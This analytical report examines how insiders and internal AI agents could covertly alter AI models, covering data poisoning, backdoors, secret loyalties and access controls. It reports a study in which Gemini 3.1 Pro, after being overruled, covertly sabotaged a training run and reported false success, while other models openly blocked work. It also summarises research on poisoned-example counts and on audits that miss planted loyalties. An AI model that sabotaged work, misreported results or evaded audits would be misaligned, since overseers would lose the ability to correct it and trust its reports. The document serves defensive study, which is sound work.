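# How insiders at an AI company could covertly change a model's behaviour

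## How a model's behaviour is set, and what a covert change is

In a covert insider change, someone with legitimate access to an AI developer's systems alters a model, or the software and instructions around it, and hides either the change or the reason for it. The insider may be an employee, a contractor, an executive, or one of the AI agents that developers now use internally to write code and manage experiments. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) treats such agents as insiders in the ordinary security sense because, like a disloyal employee, they can pursue goals the organisation never intended and try to widen their access.

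A chatbot's behaviour depends on several stages of training, on which of the resulting models the company chooses, and on the software and instructions around that model when people use it. An insider could interfere at any of these points, and the consequences differ considerably between them.

### One assistant, from base model to user

Commercial developers publish little about this sequence, so an open model is a better example. Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe every stage of its development in *Olmo 3*, and they released the data, code and intermediate versions. The large companies probably use longer and messier pipelines with the same kinds of stages.

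A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine what the model outputs for a given input. Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values and produces a base model. During pretraining, the model predicts the next word or word fragment (a token) in web pages, academic papers and code, and the training software adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions. The larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, describes a base model as rich in knowledge but nearly useless at following instructions. Given a question, it may produce more questions instead of an answer.

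Post-training turns the base model into an assistant and produces much of what a user would recognise as the assistant's manner. It takes much less time than pretraining. The 32-billion-weight reasoning assistant was evaluated about 56 days after training began, with about 47 days spent on pretraining and its follow-on stages and about nine on post-training.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. Whoever writes or selects the examples decides what a good answer looks like. The examples for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 included long worked reasoning before each answer, and the model learned to write out its reasoning in the same way.

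Preference training uses comparisons. Each record in the preference data holds a prompt and two responses, with the better one marked. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and the assistant is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, has no reward model. It trains the assistant directly on the preferred and rejected responses, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains. The Olmo team used the newer method. For the reasoning version, no human judged the pairs. The team took the preferred response from an outside model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion weights, and the rejected response from a model in the same family about fifty times smaller, on the theory that the model being trained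 would learn from the gap in quality.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader assigns each attempt a reward. The task, its tools and its grader together make up an RL environment. Ettinger and colleagues used roughly 100,000 prompts with several kinds of grader. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For code, the grader runs a set of tests. Open-ended conversation can't be checked in these ways, so another language model follows written instructions to give each response a score between 0 and 1. The wording of those instructions helps shape how the assistant converses, but the finished product doesn't contain them.

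Each of these stages yields several models. The Olmo team ran each stage several times with different settings (such as four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning), merged some of the results, and compared the candidates on benchmarks and in informal trials it calls "vibe-tests". A saved copy of the weights at any point is a checkpoint, and somebody has to pick the checkpoint that goes forward. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released with 380 checkpoints. The team built its largest model by training five specialist versions separately and then merging their weights. The merge took a few minutes.

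Engineers then export the chosen checkpoint. They convert it from the training software's format to one that serving software can read, and often quantize it, which means rewriting the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. The *K2-Horizon* release includes 23 quantized builds, so one model name can refer to several different sets of weights.

The serving stack is the software between the stored weights and the user. It routes requests, lays out the conversation in the format the model was trained on, and samples each next token from the probabilities the model produces. It may also apply filters or load an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the main ones. Minor settings in this software can have large effects without any change to the weights. *Ambient LLMs* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning methods, mentions in passing that a Llama model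 whose training documents all began with a particular marker produces degenerate output if the software leaves the marker out.

The system prompt comes last, and consists of instructions that the developer places before the user's conversation. *Ambient LLMs* reports tests in which a template file stored next to the checkpoint supplied a default system prompt. A company that hosts its own chatbot usually inserts the prompt on its own servers, where users do not see it.

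Training examples, preference data, reward models and graders affect behaviour by changing the weights, so the behaviour would remain even if the developer deleted all of them after training. Checkpoint selection and export determine which weights reach the public. Serving settings and the system prompt affect each conversation at run time without changing the stored weights. Adapters belong to both groups, because training produces them but the serving software adds them at run time. To know what it has released, a developer therefore has to test and sign off the weights, prompt and serving settings together, and this combination is the approved version.

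The order of the training stages varies more than standard diagrams suggest. The largest K2-Horizon model went through reinforcement learning first and supervised fine-tuning last. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study that follows several open models from stage to stage, lists an Apertus model with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, preference training and a further alignment stage, in that order, and a variant of Olmo 3 that skips supervised fine-tuning. Training also continues after release. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that production teams keep revising their preference data, safety policies and reward models. The Olmo team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days after the first release and published the result as Olmo 3.1. A model's behaviour is therefore not settled at any single point, and an overseer who wants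 to know which stage shaped it last has to check each model separately.

### Integrity is a different problem from theft

Security engineers distinguish between confidentiality (keeping information secret) and integrity (preventing unauthorised changes to it). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies this distinction to AI systems. A thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality, but the model the company serves still behaves as it did before. An insider who replaces the weights with an altered set breaches integrity, even if no data leaves the company.

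The defences differ too, since a limit on how much data anyone can copy out of a data centre does not stop a person inside it from adding examples to a training set. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity has had much less attention than confidentiality. They know of no integrity equivalent to the detailed framework for confidentiality in the RAND Corporation's work on securing model weights. They also think the problem is harder than its counterpart in ordinary software, where a reviewer or a scanning tool can find a malicious line of code in the file. The effect of a poisoned training example is spread across billions of weights, and no one can read the example back out of them.

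### What makes a change covert

Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". A change is covert if nobody with the authority to approve it did so, or if someone with that authority approved it but concealed its purpose.

Without that second clause, the definition would not cover changes ordered by executives, because a chief executive who orders a change to the training data has formally authorised it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that might otherwise catch them. Junior researchers have less authority, but they work directly on the data and the weights, and their work there attracts less notice inside the organisation than an executive's would.

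An announced policy change is not covert, even if users dislike it. For example, if a company states in its published specification that its assistant will favour the company's own products, the assistant's loyalty is overt. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) sets such cases aside as matters that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to handle.

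Honest mistakes are not covert changes either, though outsiders can find the two hard to tell apart. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended, but only internal records could confirm that. Mistakes are still useful evidence about covert changes, because they show how long an alteration can go unnoticed even when nobody is trying to hide it. A deliberate change of similar size, made by someone who knew the company's checks, would presumably last at least as long.

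### From sabotage to secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage, which makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, and subversion, which makes it serve someone's interests. They regard sabotage as fairly easy to catch, because developers measure performance constantly and would see a drop. That seems right for a general decline, but a decline on one narrow task that the benchmarks don't cover could go unnoticed for much longer.

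In one ranking of three kinds of subversion, the mildest is a broad bias, such as a consistent slant towards one government's positions. Because the slant appears in every relevant conversation, evaluators can find it by asking enough political questions. It is less clear how they should respond, because people disagree about what neutral answers would look like, and it is difficult to trace a slant to particular training examples among trillions of tokens.

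A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger might be a phrase, a random string, or something in the context, such as signs that code belongs to a government agency. A model with a backdoor will look normal in tests that don't include the trigger, which is why Banerjee and Aarne place backdoors above bias. Backdoors are already practical. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who had no inside access, placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used in training its R1 model. Users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails.

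The secret loyalty is at the top of the ranking. Kwon and colleagues define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without this being disclosed to operators, auditors or users. The principal could be a state, a company executive or some other powerful party. Joe Kwon's separate essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026) contrasts a secret loyalty with a backdoor by what the attacker has to specify. An attacker planting a backdoor fixes both the trigger and the response during training, whereas an attacker instilling a secret loyalty fixes only a goal, and the model works out in each situation what would serve it. The model therefore has to be capable enough to represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity, and judge whether acting on it would risk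 discovery.

Banerjee and Aarne argue instead that the difference lies in how capable the model is, and that the attacker's method may be identical in both cases. The same poisoned data that gives a weak model a crude bias might give a stronger one a loyalty that it acts on strategically. If they are right, a developer cannot assume that a data-poisoning technique that had little effect on last year's model will have little effect on the next one. They judged that the models available when they wrote could not yet scheme for an attacker in this way, but expected that to change soon.

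The categories overlap, though the ranking tends to obscure this. Banerjee and Aarne reserve their top category for models that need no trigger. Kwon and colleagues' definition of a secret loyalty has no such condition, so a model that favours its principal only after it receives a password has both a backdoor and a secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models of roughly this mixed type, whose loyalties show only under specific conditions. It is still unclear whether current methods can produce a broad loyalty, where the model looks for its own opportunities to favour its principal.

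The ranking orders planted behaviours by how hard they are to find and how much harm they could do, so it is a poor guide to how likely each one is. A crude bias takes far less skill to install than a loyalty, and it may be all that an insider with modest aims wants.

### Access, visibility and persistence

The same planted behaviour can enter through several layers, and a defender has to ask three questions about each. One is about access: who can make the change, and can they make it alone? Software permissions determine this, so job titles are a poor guide. Internal AI agents hold permissions too.

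Visibility is how likely a colleague, a user or an automated check is to detect the change, and how soon. Each has access to different information, and a user sees only the model's outputs. A colleague can review a whole system prompt in a few minutes, but no one can read a few hundred thousand preference pairs with the same care.

Persistence is how many restarts, later training runs and model generations the change survives. A line in a system prompt lasts until someone restores the old text. A behaviour in the weights remains even if the data that produced it is deleted, and it carries over to every checkpoint trained from the altered one unless later training removes it.

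## Who can touch each layer in a post-training organisation

No AI laboratory publishes its permissions, so outsiders cannot be certain who can edit a preference dataset or replace a checkpoint. Technical reports describe the work in some detail but rarely mention who could do it alone. Information about access has to come from company statements, court papers, former employees and a fair amount of inference from what each job requires.

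### The jobs and what they need

Annotators write example responses and rank pairs of answers, often as contractors for an outside data vendor. An annotator probably sees a batch of prompts and the instructions for judging them, and can change only the records in that batch. A manager at the vendor can change whole deliveries before the developer receives them. Neither needs to see the weights.

Ordinary users also have a little influence. Banerjee and Aarne point out that if a developer trains on user feedback, outsiders could gradually shift a model by giving a thumbs-up to the answers they want. But most post-training data comes from private sources, so tampering with it generally takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet this data less strictly than text from the public web, where people expect attackers.

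Data engineers collect the deliveries, remove bad records, and set each source's share of the training data. They need permission to read and change most of that data. They also maintain the filters, and a person who can read a filter can work out what it will miss. This is one reason Banerjee and Aarne expect poisoning by insiders to succeed more often than poisoning from outside.

Post-training researchers probably have the broadest hands-on access. The Olmo 3 team handled every stage, from the fine-tuning examples to the choice of checkpoint. A large company presumably divides this work among more people, but Banerjee and Aarne write that its junior researchers and engineers still have access to pipelines, data and weights.

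RL environment builders, who often work for outside firms, deliver tasks with their tools and graders. They know exactly what a grader rewards, and they don't normally need access to the model it will train. A developer that runs a delivered environment without reading the code relies on the supplier's own controls.

Training-infrastructure engineers maintain the software that loads the data, runs the jobs and saves the checkpoints, so they can affect what a model learns without editing any examples. Release engineers convert the chosen checkpoint and copy it to the location the servers load it from. Inference engineers run the serving stack. They need to read the weights but have no obvious need to alter them. Product staff write the system prompt. xAI once blamed an edit to Grok's system prompt on a single employee, so one person, whatever their job, could evidently make such a change there.

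Executives rarely edit any layer themselves, but they approve the results. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), an Apollo Research report, finds that consequential go/no-go decisions still rest with humans such as chief executives, chief scientists, the officers in charge of safety policy, and safety and security committees. Team leads presumably handle smaller approvals, such as accepting a new dataset or grader.

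The table shows each role's access to each layer. "(D)" marks access that a published source describes. Every other entry is an inference from the work the role involves, and a dash means the role gives no obvious reason for access.

| Role | Fine-tuning examples | Preference data and reward models | RL environments and graders | Training code and weights | Serving stack | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
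| Annotators and data vendors | Write their share | Rank their share | – | – | – | – |
| Data engineers | Change | Change | Read | Read code | – | – |
| Post-training researchers | Change (D) | Change (D) | Change (D) | Change (D) | Read | Read |
| RL environment builders | – | – | Write their own | – | – | – |
| Training-infrastructure engineers | Read | Read | Read | Change (D) | Read | – |
| Release engineers | – | – | – | Export weights | Change | Read |
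| Inference engineers | – | – | – | Read weights | Change | Read |
| Product staff | – | – | – | – | Read settings | Change |
| Executives | Order changes | Order changes | Order changes | Approve release (D) | Order changes | Order changes |
| Internal AI agents | Write and filter | Rank responses | Supply rewards (D) | Write code (D) | Write code | Propose edits |

The evidence for the entries labelled "documented" is weaker than the label suggests. The entries for researchers and training engineers rest on one open project and on Banerjee and Aarne's general description. Neither source shows whether one person could make the change without a colleague's approval, which is what a defender most needs to know.

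### Access in practice

Employees' permissions can be much wider than their jobs require. In November 2026 Reuters reported (in a story carried by The Indian Express) that some OpenAI employees had been raising security concerns with the company's leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that it stored most of its code in one shared repository. Anyone with access to the code could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's density and complexity may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search through that much material.

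OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository excludes the model weights and some of its code. It said it invests heavily in security against insiders as well as criminals and states. One of Reuters's sources said that a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August to improve its security infrastructure.

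Most of these complaints are about confidentiality, but the one about internal tools is more relevant to integrity. Three people told Reuters that employees often modified tools such as the sandboxes in which researchers stress-test new models, and that nobody consistently tested those modifications for security problems. If that is right, staff changes to some of the testing tools could receive less scrutiny than the models themselves. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

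Giving staff wide access also helps outsiders, because anyone who takes over an employee's account gets that employee's permissions. The security firm Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers, with help from an Anthropic model, broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees in July 2026 and reached internal systems, including the shared repository.

Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer on OpenAI's product team, on 9 October 2026, and prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept oral communications. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, they allege that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room he was not authorised to enter, and that security staff later found a similar device in his bag. The allegations have not been proved, and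 the authorities have not publicly established that any recording reached a foreign government or that the Saudi government was involved. The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026) reports that his lawyer called the allegations out of character and stressed that he is not charged with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

One allegation is relevant to access, although the charge has nothing to do with altering a model. Reuters, citing a court filing, reported that Alfozan used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. When a tool can search everything its user is allowed to read, a disloyal employee can get more out of the same broad permissions.

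The closest public case to tampering happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024 it confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, according to its statement as quoted by Futurism. It said the interference had not affected its commercial projects or its large models. In an internal notice the following month, ByteDance accused the intern, surnamed Tian, of writing and altering code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, according to the Taiwanese news report *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬* from 聯合新聞網. A person inside ByteDance said Tian had repeatedly denied it and blamed another intern.

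Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* reported that the company was seeking 8 million yuan and a public apology from the former intern, Tian Keyu. IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, a Chinese summary of an October 2026 Bloomberg report, reported that the court found him in breach of contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, and that he lost all his wages. Tian, who now runs an AI start-up, admitted to Bloomberg that he had been wrong, but he described something simpler than altering code. He said he had shut down a program that another intern was running, to free computing power for other researchers.

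The two accounts disagree about what he did, and a finding of breach of contract could fit either. In both, an intern was able to interfere with a colleague's work on shared systems. This wasted computing resources, and there is no sign that anyone tried to give a model a hidden preference. Even so, the company says there was still a dispute afterwards about which intern was responsible.

Insiders can also keep access after they no longer need it. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes a Beijing company that told an engineer's department to move its files to new servers and said the department would lose access to the old ones. About a month later, the engineer's old login still worked, and he used administrator privileges to delete another department's files. Prosecutors concluded that he did it to make room for an acquaintance's model. Although deleting files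 is one of the least subtle things an insider can do, it ran for 17 hours before maintenance staff noticed. The deletion destroyed 89 terabytes of data, including training material and models the company had developed itself. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison.

### AI agents as insiders

A table of human jobs leaves out much of the work inside an AI developer, because AI agents do it. Pistillo and colleagues report that, as of November 2026, Claude had written more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. An agent leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request while people supervise, correct it and approve the output.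 Across the industry, agents also generate and filter pretraining data and supply the reward signal in post-training.

People directly review very little agent activity. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that less than 0.01% of it reaches dedicated human safety review. OpenAI's own reporting implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions went to a person for review. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. Staff read about 50 of them, or at most 0.0001% of the total.

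These numbers measure how often a safety reviewer reads a transcript that an automated monitor has already flagged. They leave out ordinary code review, in which a colleague checks a change before merging it, so they do not mean that nobody looks at 99.99% of the code. It is unclear how careful that review is. Pistillo and colleagues quote an admission from within the industry that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Pistillo and colleagues also know of no published test of how reliably the human safety reviewers catch problems.

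An agent can keep acting even after a monitor quickly flags it. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours.

An agent may also be working for a disloyal human. Researchers who evaluate models often use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the guardrails of the public ones, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. An employee without the skill to alter a training run could ask such a model for help, and it would be less likely to refuse. The request would at least leave a record if the company keeps its logs and can match each agent's actions to the person who instructed it.

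Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of an agent acting on its own account, which Anthropic published as *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They placed models from several companies in a simulated AI laboratory, as the main research agent on a fictional project. The simulated team planned to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent had objected because it believed the model would then be unable to say that it withdrew consent, but the project lead had overruled it.

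Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the model that covertly altered the experiment. In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, it set the training run up to finish normally without removing anything, then posted a summary reporting success. It disclosed the change only after the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved inputs and whether the summary had left out any local changes. Without those questions, the simulated team would have shipped a checkpoint that it wrongly believed it had modified.

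Gemini intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs, and in another eight without permission but told the team. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acted covertly in one of 20 runs. The other ten models never acted covertly in 200 runs, though several often blocked or changed the work openly (Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20). An agent that openly overrides its instructions is still a problem for the people running the project, but they know what happened and can reverse it.

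These rates are a poor guide to how often real agents would behave this way. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and refined the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the results can't be used to rank the models. Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It acted covertly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, but these are too few runs to tell whether the suspicion made a difference. The result still shows that a current model, given ordinary research permissions and a reason to object, will sometimes change an experiment and hide it. Direct questions exposed the change in this case, but a developer that can independently check what the run loaded would be unwise to rely on the agent's honesty instead.

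### Executives or junior staff

Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers, less likely than hostile states, though a state may recruit an insider. They worry about people at both the top and bottom of the hierarchy, and there is room to disagree about which group deserves more attention.

An executive has more to gain from a model that is secretly loyal to its owner. Banerjee and Aarne think the temptation would be strongest if a company suddenly pulled far ahead in capability, when a chief executive could use such a model to influence policy and public debate. They cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as precedents for what can happen when power is concentrated and unaccountable. Access controls also offer little protection against someone with the authority to override them.

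The argument for worrying more about junior staff is that they already have the access they need and can act alone. An executive who can't edit training data has to persuade or instruct someone who can, and each person involved is a potential witness. The law may also deter junior staff less than expected. Espionage law clearly applies where a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the US computer-fraud statute, but Banerjee and Aarne say that, to their knowledge, no court has tested it against an employee who subverts a model using access the company granted.

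The cases above all involve interns and engineers, but this is only weak evidence that executives are less dangerous. A company has much more reason to investigate an intern than to investigate the person who runs it, so a change that a chief executive ordered might never become publicly known.

AI agents seem likely to shift the opportunity for covert changes from junior employees towards executives. Pistillo and colleagues find that developers have handed research tasks to agents much faster than decisions about research, which senior people still make. If that continues, fewer junior employees will handle data and weights directly, and an executive who wants a covert change may be able to give the job to an agent instead of a researcher who could refuse or report it. Agents can also influence the decisions that people approve. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose,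 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour.

Present evidence suggests that crude or spiteful changes are more likely to come from junior staff, and that changes designed to increase somebody's power are more likely to come from executives. Requiring a second person's approval should stop most junior employees from acting alone. It does much less to stop an executive who appoints the approver, so in that case the check has to come from people who don't report to the executive.

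## Poisoning supervised fine-tuning data

More people can probably alter the fine-tuning examples than any other part of the system. An insider who plants examples of a behaviour doesn't have to edit the weights directly, because the ordinary training run will teach the model that behaviour.

### How examples become behaviour

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make each token of the example response to a prompt more probable. It does this by reducing the sum of −log p over the response's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. Unexpected tokens produce larger adjustments. At the model's output, the adjustment is proportional to 1 − p, so a token given a probability of 1% produces nearly the largest adjustment possible, while one given 99% produces almost none.

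This arithmetic gives a small, consistent set of odd examples disproportionate influence. Suppose 10,000 examples show ordinary answers to ordinary questions, and 100 show a strange answer in one particular situation. A competent assistant already assigns fairly high probability to most of the 10,000 answers, so training on them changes it little. The 100 strange answers are improbable at first, and they all shift the model in the same direction. If none of the ordinary examples covers that situation, very little in the data counteracts the shift.

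In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. Mixing in a hundred times more unrelated clean data made little difference to how many poisoned examples this took. But further training the poisoned model on about 100 examples that answered German questions in English reduced the trigger's success rate to below 30%. A defender who knows what has been planted can write such examples, but one who doesn't has to hope that later training happens to include similar ones.

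### How many examples it takes

Earlier research on poisoning pretraining data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. If so, large models would be hard to poison, because even a small percentage of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

Souly and colleagues tested this in pretraining first. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but did not work reliably at any size with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

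The figure of 250 therefore applies to pretraining and to a very simple behaviour. The separate fine-tuning experiments used two models that were already assistants, GPT-3.5 Turbo and an 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1. In most of them, the poisoned data was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the dataset, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. In the German version, the trigger worked more than 80% of the time once the data held between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whatever the size of the dataset. In one formula that Souly and colleagues fitted, the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so a hundredfold increase from 1,000 examples requires only about a quarter more poisoned examples. They caution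 that other formulas would fit the same results.

A defender can't treat 50 poisoned examples as a safe threshold, because changing a single training setting moved the required number between 20 and 90. Benchmarks are little help either. One Llama model scored 95% on an easy science test before fine-tuning, 50% after fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples, and 75% when 100 of the 1,000 examples were poisoned. A manager choosing between the two fine-tuned models on that score would have released the poisoned one. Souly and colleagues suggest that it may have scored higher simply because its training data was more varied.

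Clean data may not even be neutral: *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a set-up in which diluting the poisoned examples strengthened their effect.

Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. An insider is unlikely to poison training data just to make a model produce gibberish, so the finding may not apply to the attacks an insider would attempt.

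### Why the route suits insiders

Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into the training set, not the number of examples needed. An outsider who posts poisoned pages on the web cannot control whether they pass the developer's filters or are selected for training, which is why Banerjee and Aarne describe such attacks as "spray and pray". An insider with write access to the fine-tuning data, which is mostly private, can add the text directly.

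Banerjee and Aarne believe that companies vet this data less strictly than web text, but their view does not rest on a measurement. Each fine-tuning example may well get more human attention than a web page does, because fine-tuning sets are tiny compared with pretraining corpora and developers care a great deal about their quality. But a reviewer looking for clumsy or incorrect answers could easily pass a fluent answer that somebody planted.

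### Auditing a model with a planted loyalty

A backdoor that switches language is convenient to measure, but an insider with a political or commercial motive would probably want a model that favours someone. Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026) tests whether auditors would notice such a model. They fine-tuned the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion-weight versions of Qwen 2.5, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each model would encourage a user towards extreme and harmful acts that benefited one politician, but only if the user already showed extreme views that would help that politician. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

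The three models, from smallest to largest, showed the behaviour in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of 200 test conversations that met the condition. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the condition was missing, and in at most 1% where the user supported a different politician. These figures are probably slightly too high, because another AI model did the labelling and a hand check of 50 labels found five errors, all false positives. On everyday conversations, the models' word probabilities barely differed from those of the original Qwen models, so a routine before-and-after comparison would have shown almost no difference.

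The audits were black-box, so the auditor could exchange text with the model but could not inspect its weights. Lamerton and Roger used five fixed techniques. They asked the model directly about its loyalties, began its answer for it (openly or in a supposedly private scratchpad), dropped the assistant format and let it continue a text, or let it write both sides of a conversation. They repeated the techniques at five levels of auditor knowledge and collected 150 responses from each model at each level. The table shows the share of responses that revealed the loyalty.

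| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The condition that activates this one | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Knowing the condition did not help without also knowing the name. A cruder variant of the 7-billion-weight model also escaped detection at the first three levels, even though it showed loyalty to other politicians in 19 of 100 test conversations.

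The rates in the fourth row are low, but they are per response. If 5% of responses gave the loyalty away and the responses were independent, an auditor who collected 100 of them would have a 99% chance of getting at least one that did. Recognising it would be harder, because models questioned this way often go along with the questioner and make up hidden loyalties. Lamerton and Roger read 106 confessions that an automated judge had accepted and rejected 35 of them. They could do that because they knew the right answer, which a real auditor would not.

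Lamerton and Roger also tried Petri, an automated auditor in which one AI model plays a series of users and holds long conversations with the target. It never set off the planted behaviour at the first three levels. With full knowledge, it succeeded in 40% to 50% of its 20 conversations with each model. However, the smallest *untrained* model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of the same tests, apparently because it would go along with extreme prompts anyway. An auditor therefore needs a comparison to interpret such results. When Lamerton and Roger ran the fixed techniques with full knowledge and substituted four other politicians' names, 18% of the 7-billion-weight model's responses about the right politician looked loyal, compared with 4% to 8% of those about the others.

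In principle, an auditor could work through a list of suspects. Lamerton and Roger suggest about 20 Petri conversations for each pairing of a name with a condition, so 50 names and 20 conditions would take 20,000 conversations. A developer worried about its own staff could start with some obvious names, such as its executives, investors and the governments that might recruit an employee.

The tests used a single scenario and open models that were small by 2026 standards. Nobody trained the models further after planting the loyalty, and the later stages of a commercial pipeline might weaken such a behaviour. The loyalty was also unreliable outside the kind of conversation used to test it, and a behaviour that rarely appears is hard to find. The zeros in the table are therefore good evidence that a conversational audit can miss a planted loyalty completely, but we can infer little from them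 about how often this would happen with a frontier model.

### Reading the data instead

Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-weight models on poisoned examples mixed with ordinary conversations, with the poison making up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the examples. The models still showed the behaviour, at rates of 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% respectively, and the differences are within sampling error.

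The experiment diluted the poison by adding clean data, so all three models still trained on poisoned examples about 48,000 times. The result is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that clean data does not cancel the effect of poisoned data, but it does not show that a handful of examples can instil a loyalty. If anything, it suggests that a loyalty needs many. The same 7-billion-weight model learned a simple fixed-trigger backdoor from fewer than 900 examples, but needed a full training set of roughly 60,000 for the loyalty to reach about 70%. One set-up can't establish how general that gap is, but if it is general, an insider who wants a loyalty has to get far more poisoned data past colleagues than one who wants a trigger phrase.

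Lamerton and Roger searched the data by asking Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate 100 random conversations from each mixture. It rated how concerning each conversation was as training data, from 1 to 5, with no hint about what might be wrong. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% it was one of three. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation.

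That is fair for data this heavily poisoned, although the counts are tiny. They also measure only how many alarms were genuine, and Lamerton and Roger do not report how many poisoned conversations the monitor missed. By a rough estimate, the monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. A random 100 conversations should contain 12 or 13 poisoned ones at a 12.5% poisoning rate, and five got the top rating. At 3.125%, there should be about three, and one got the top rating.

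The monitor's task was also fairly easy, because much of the poisoned material openly encouraged violence. Product recommendations that favoured one company would look far milder. According to Banerjee and Aarne, researchers have produced poisoned data that gets past filters even when the filters are given an exact description of the attack.

### The arithmetic of a spot check

Developers can also have people read a random sample. If a fraction q of the examples is poisoned and a reviewer reads n of them at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned example is

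1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The lowest share of poisoned examples that Lamerton and Roger tested was 3.125%. At that share, a reviewer who reads 100 examples has a 96% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. At a share of 0.01%, a reviewer who reads 1,000 examples has only about a 10% chance.

| Poisoned share | 100 read | 1,000 read | 10,000 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.125% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
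| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
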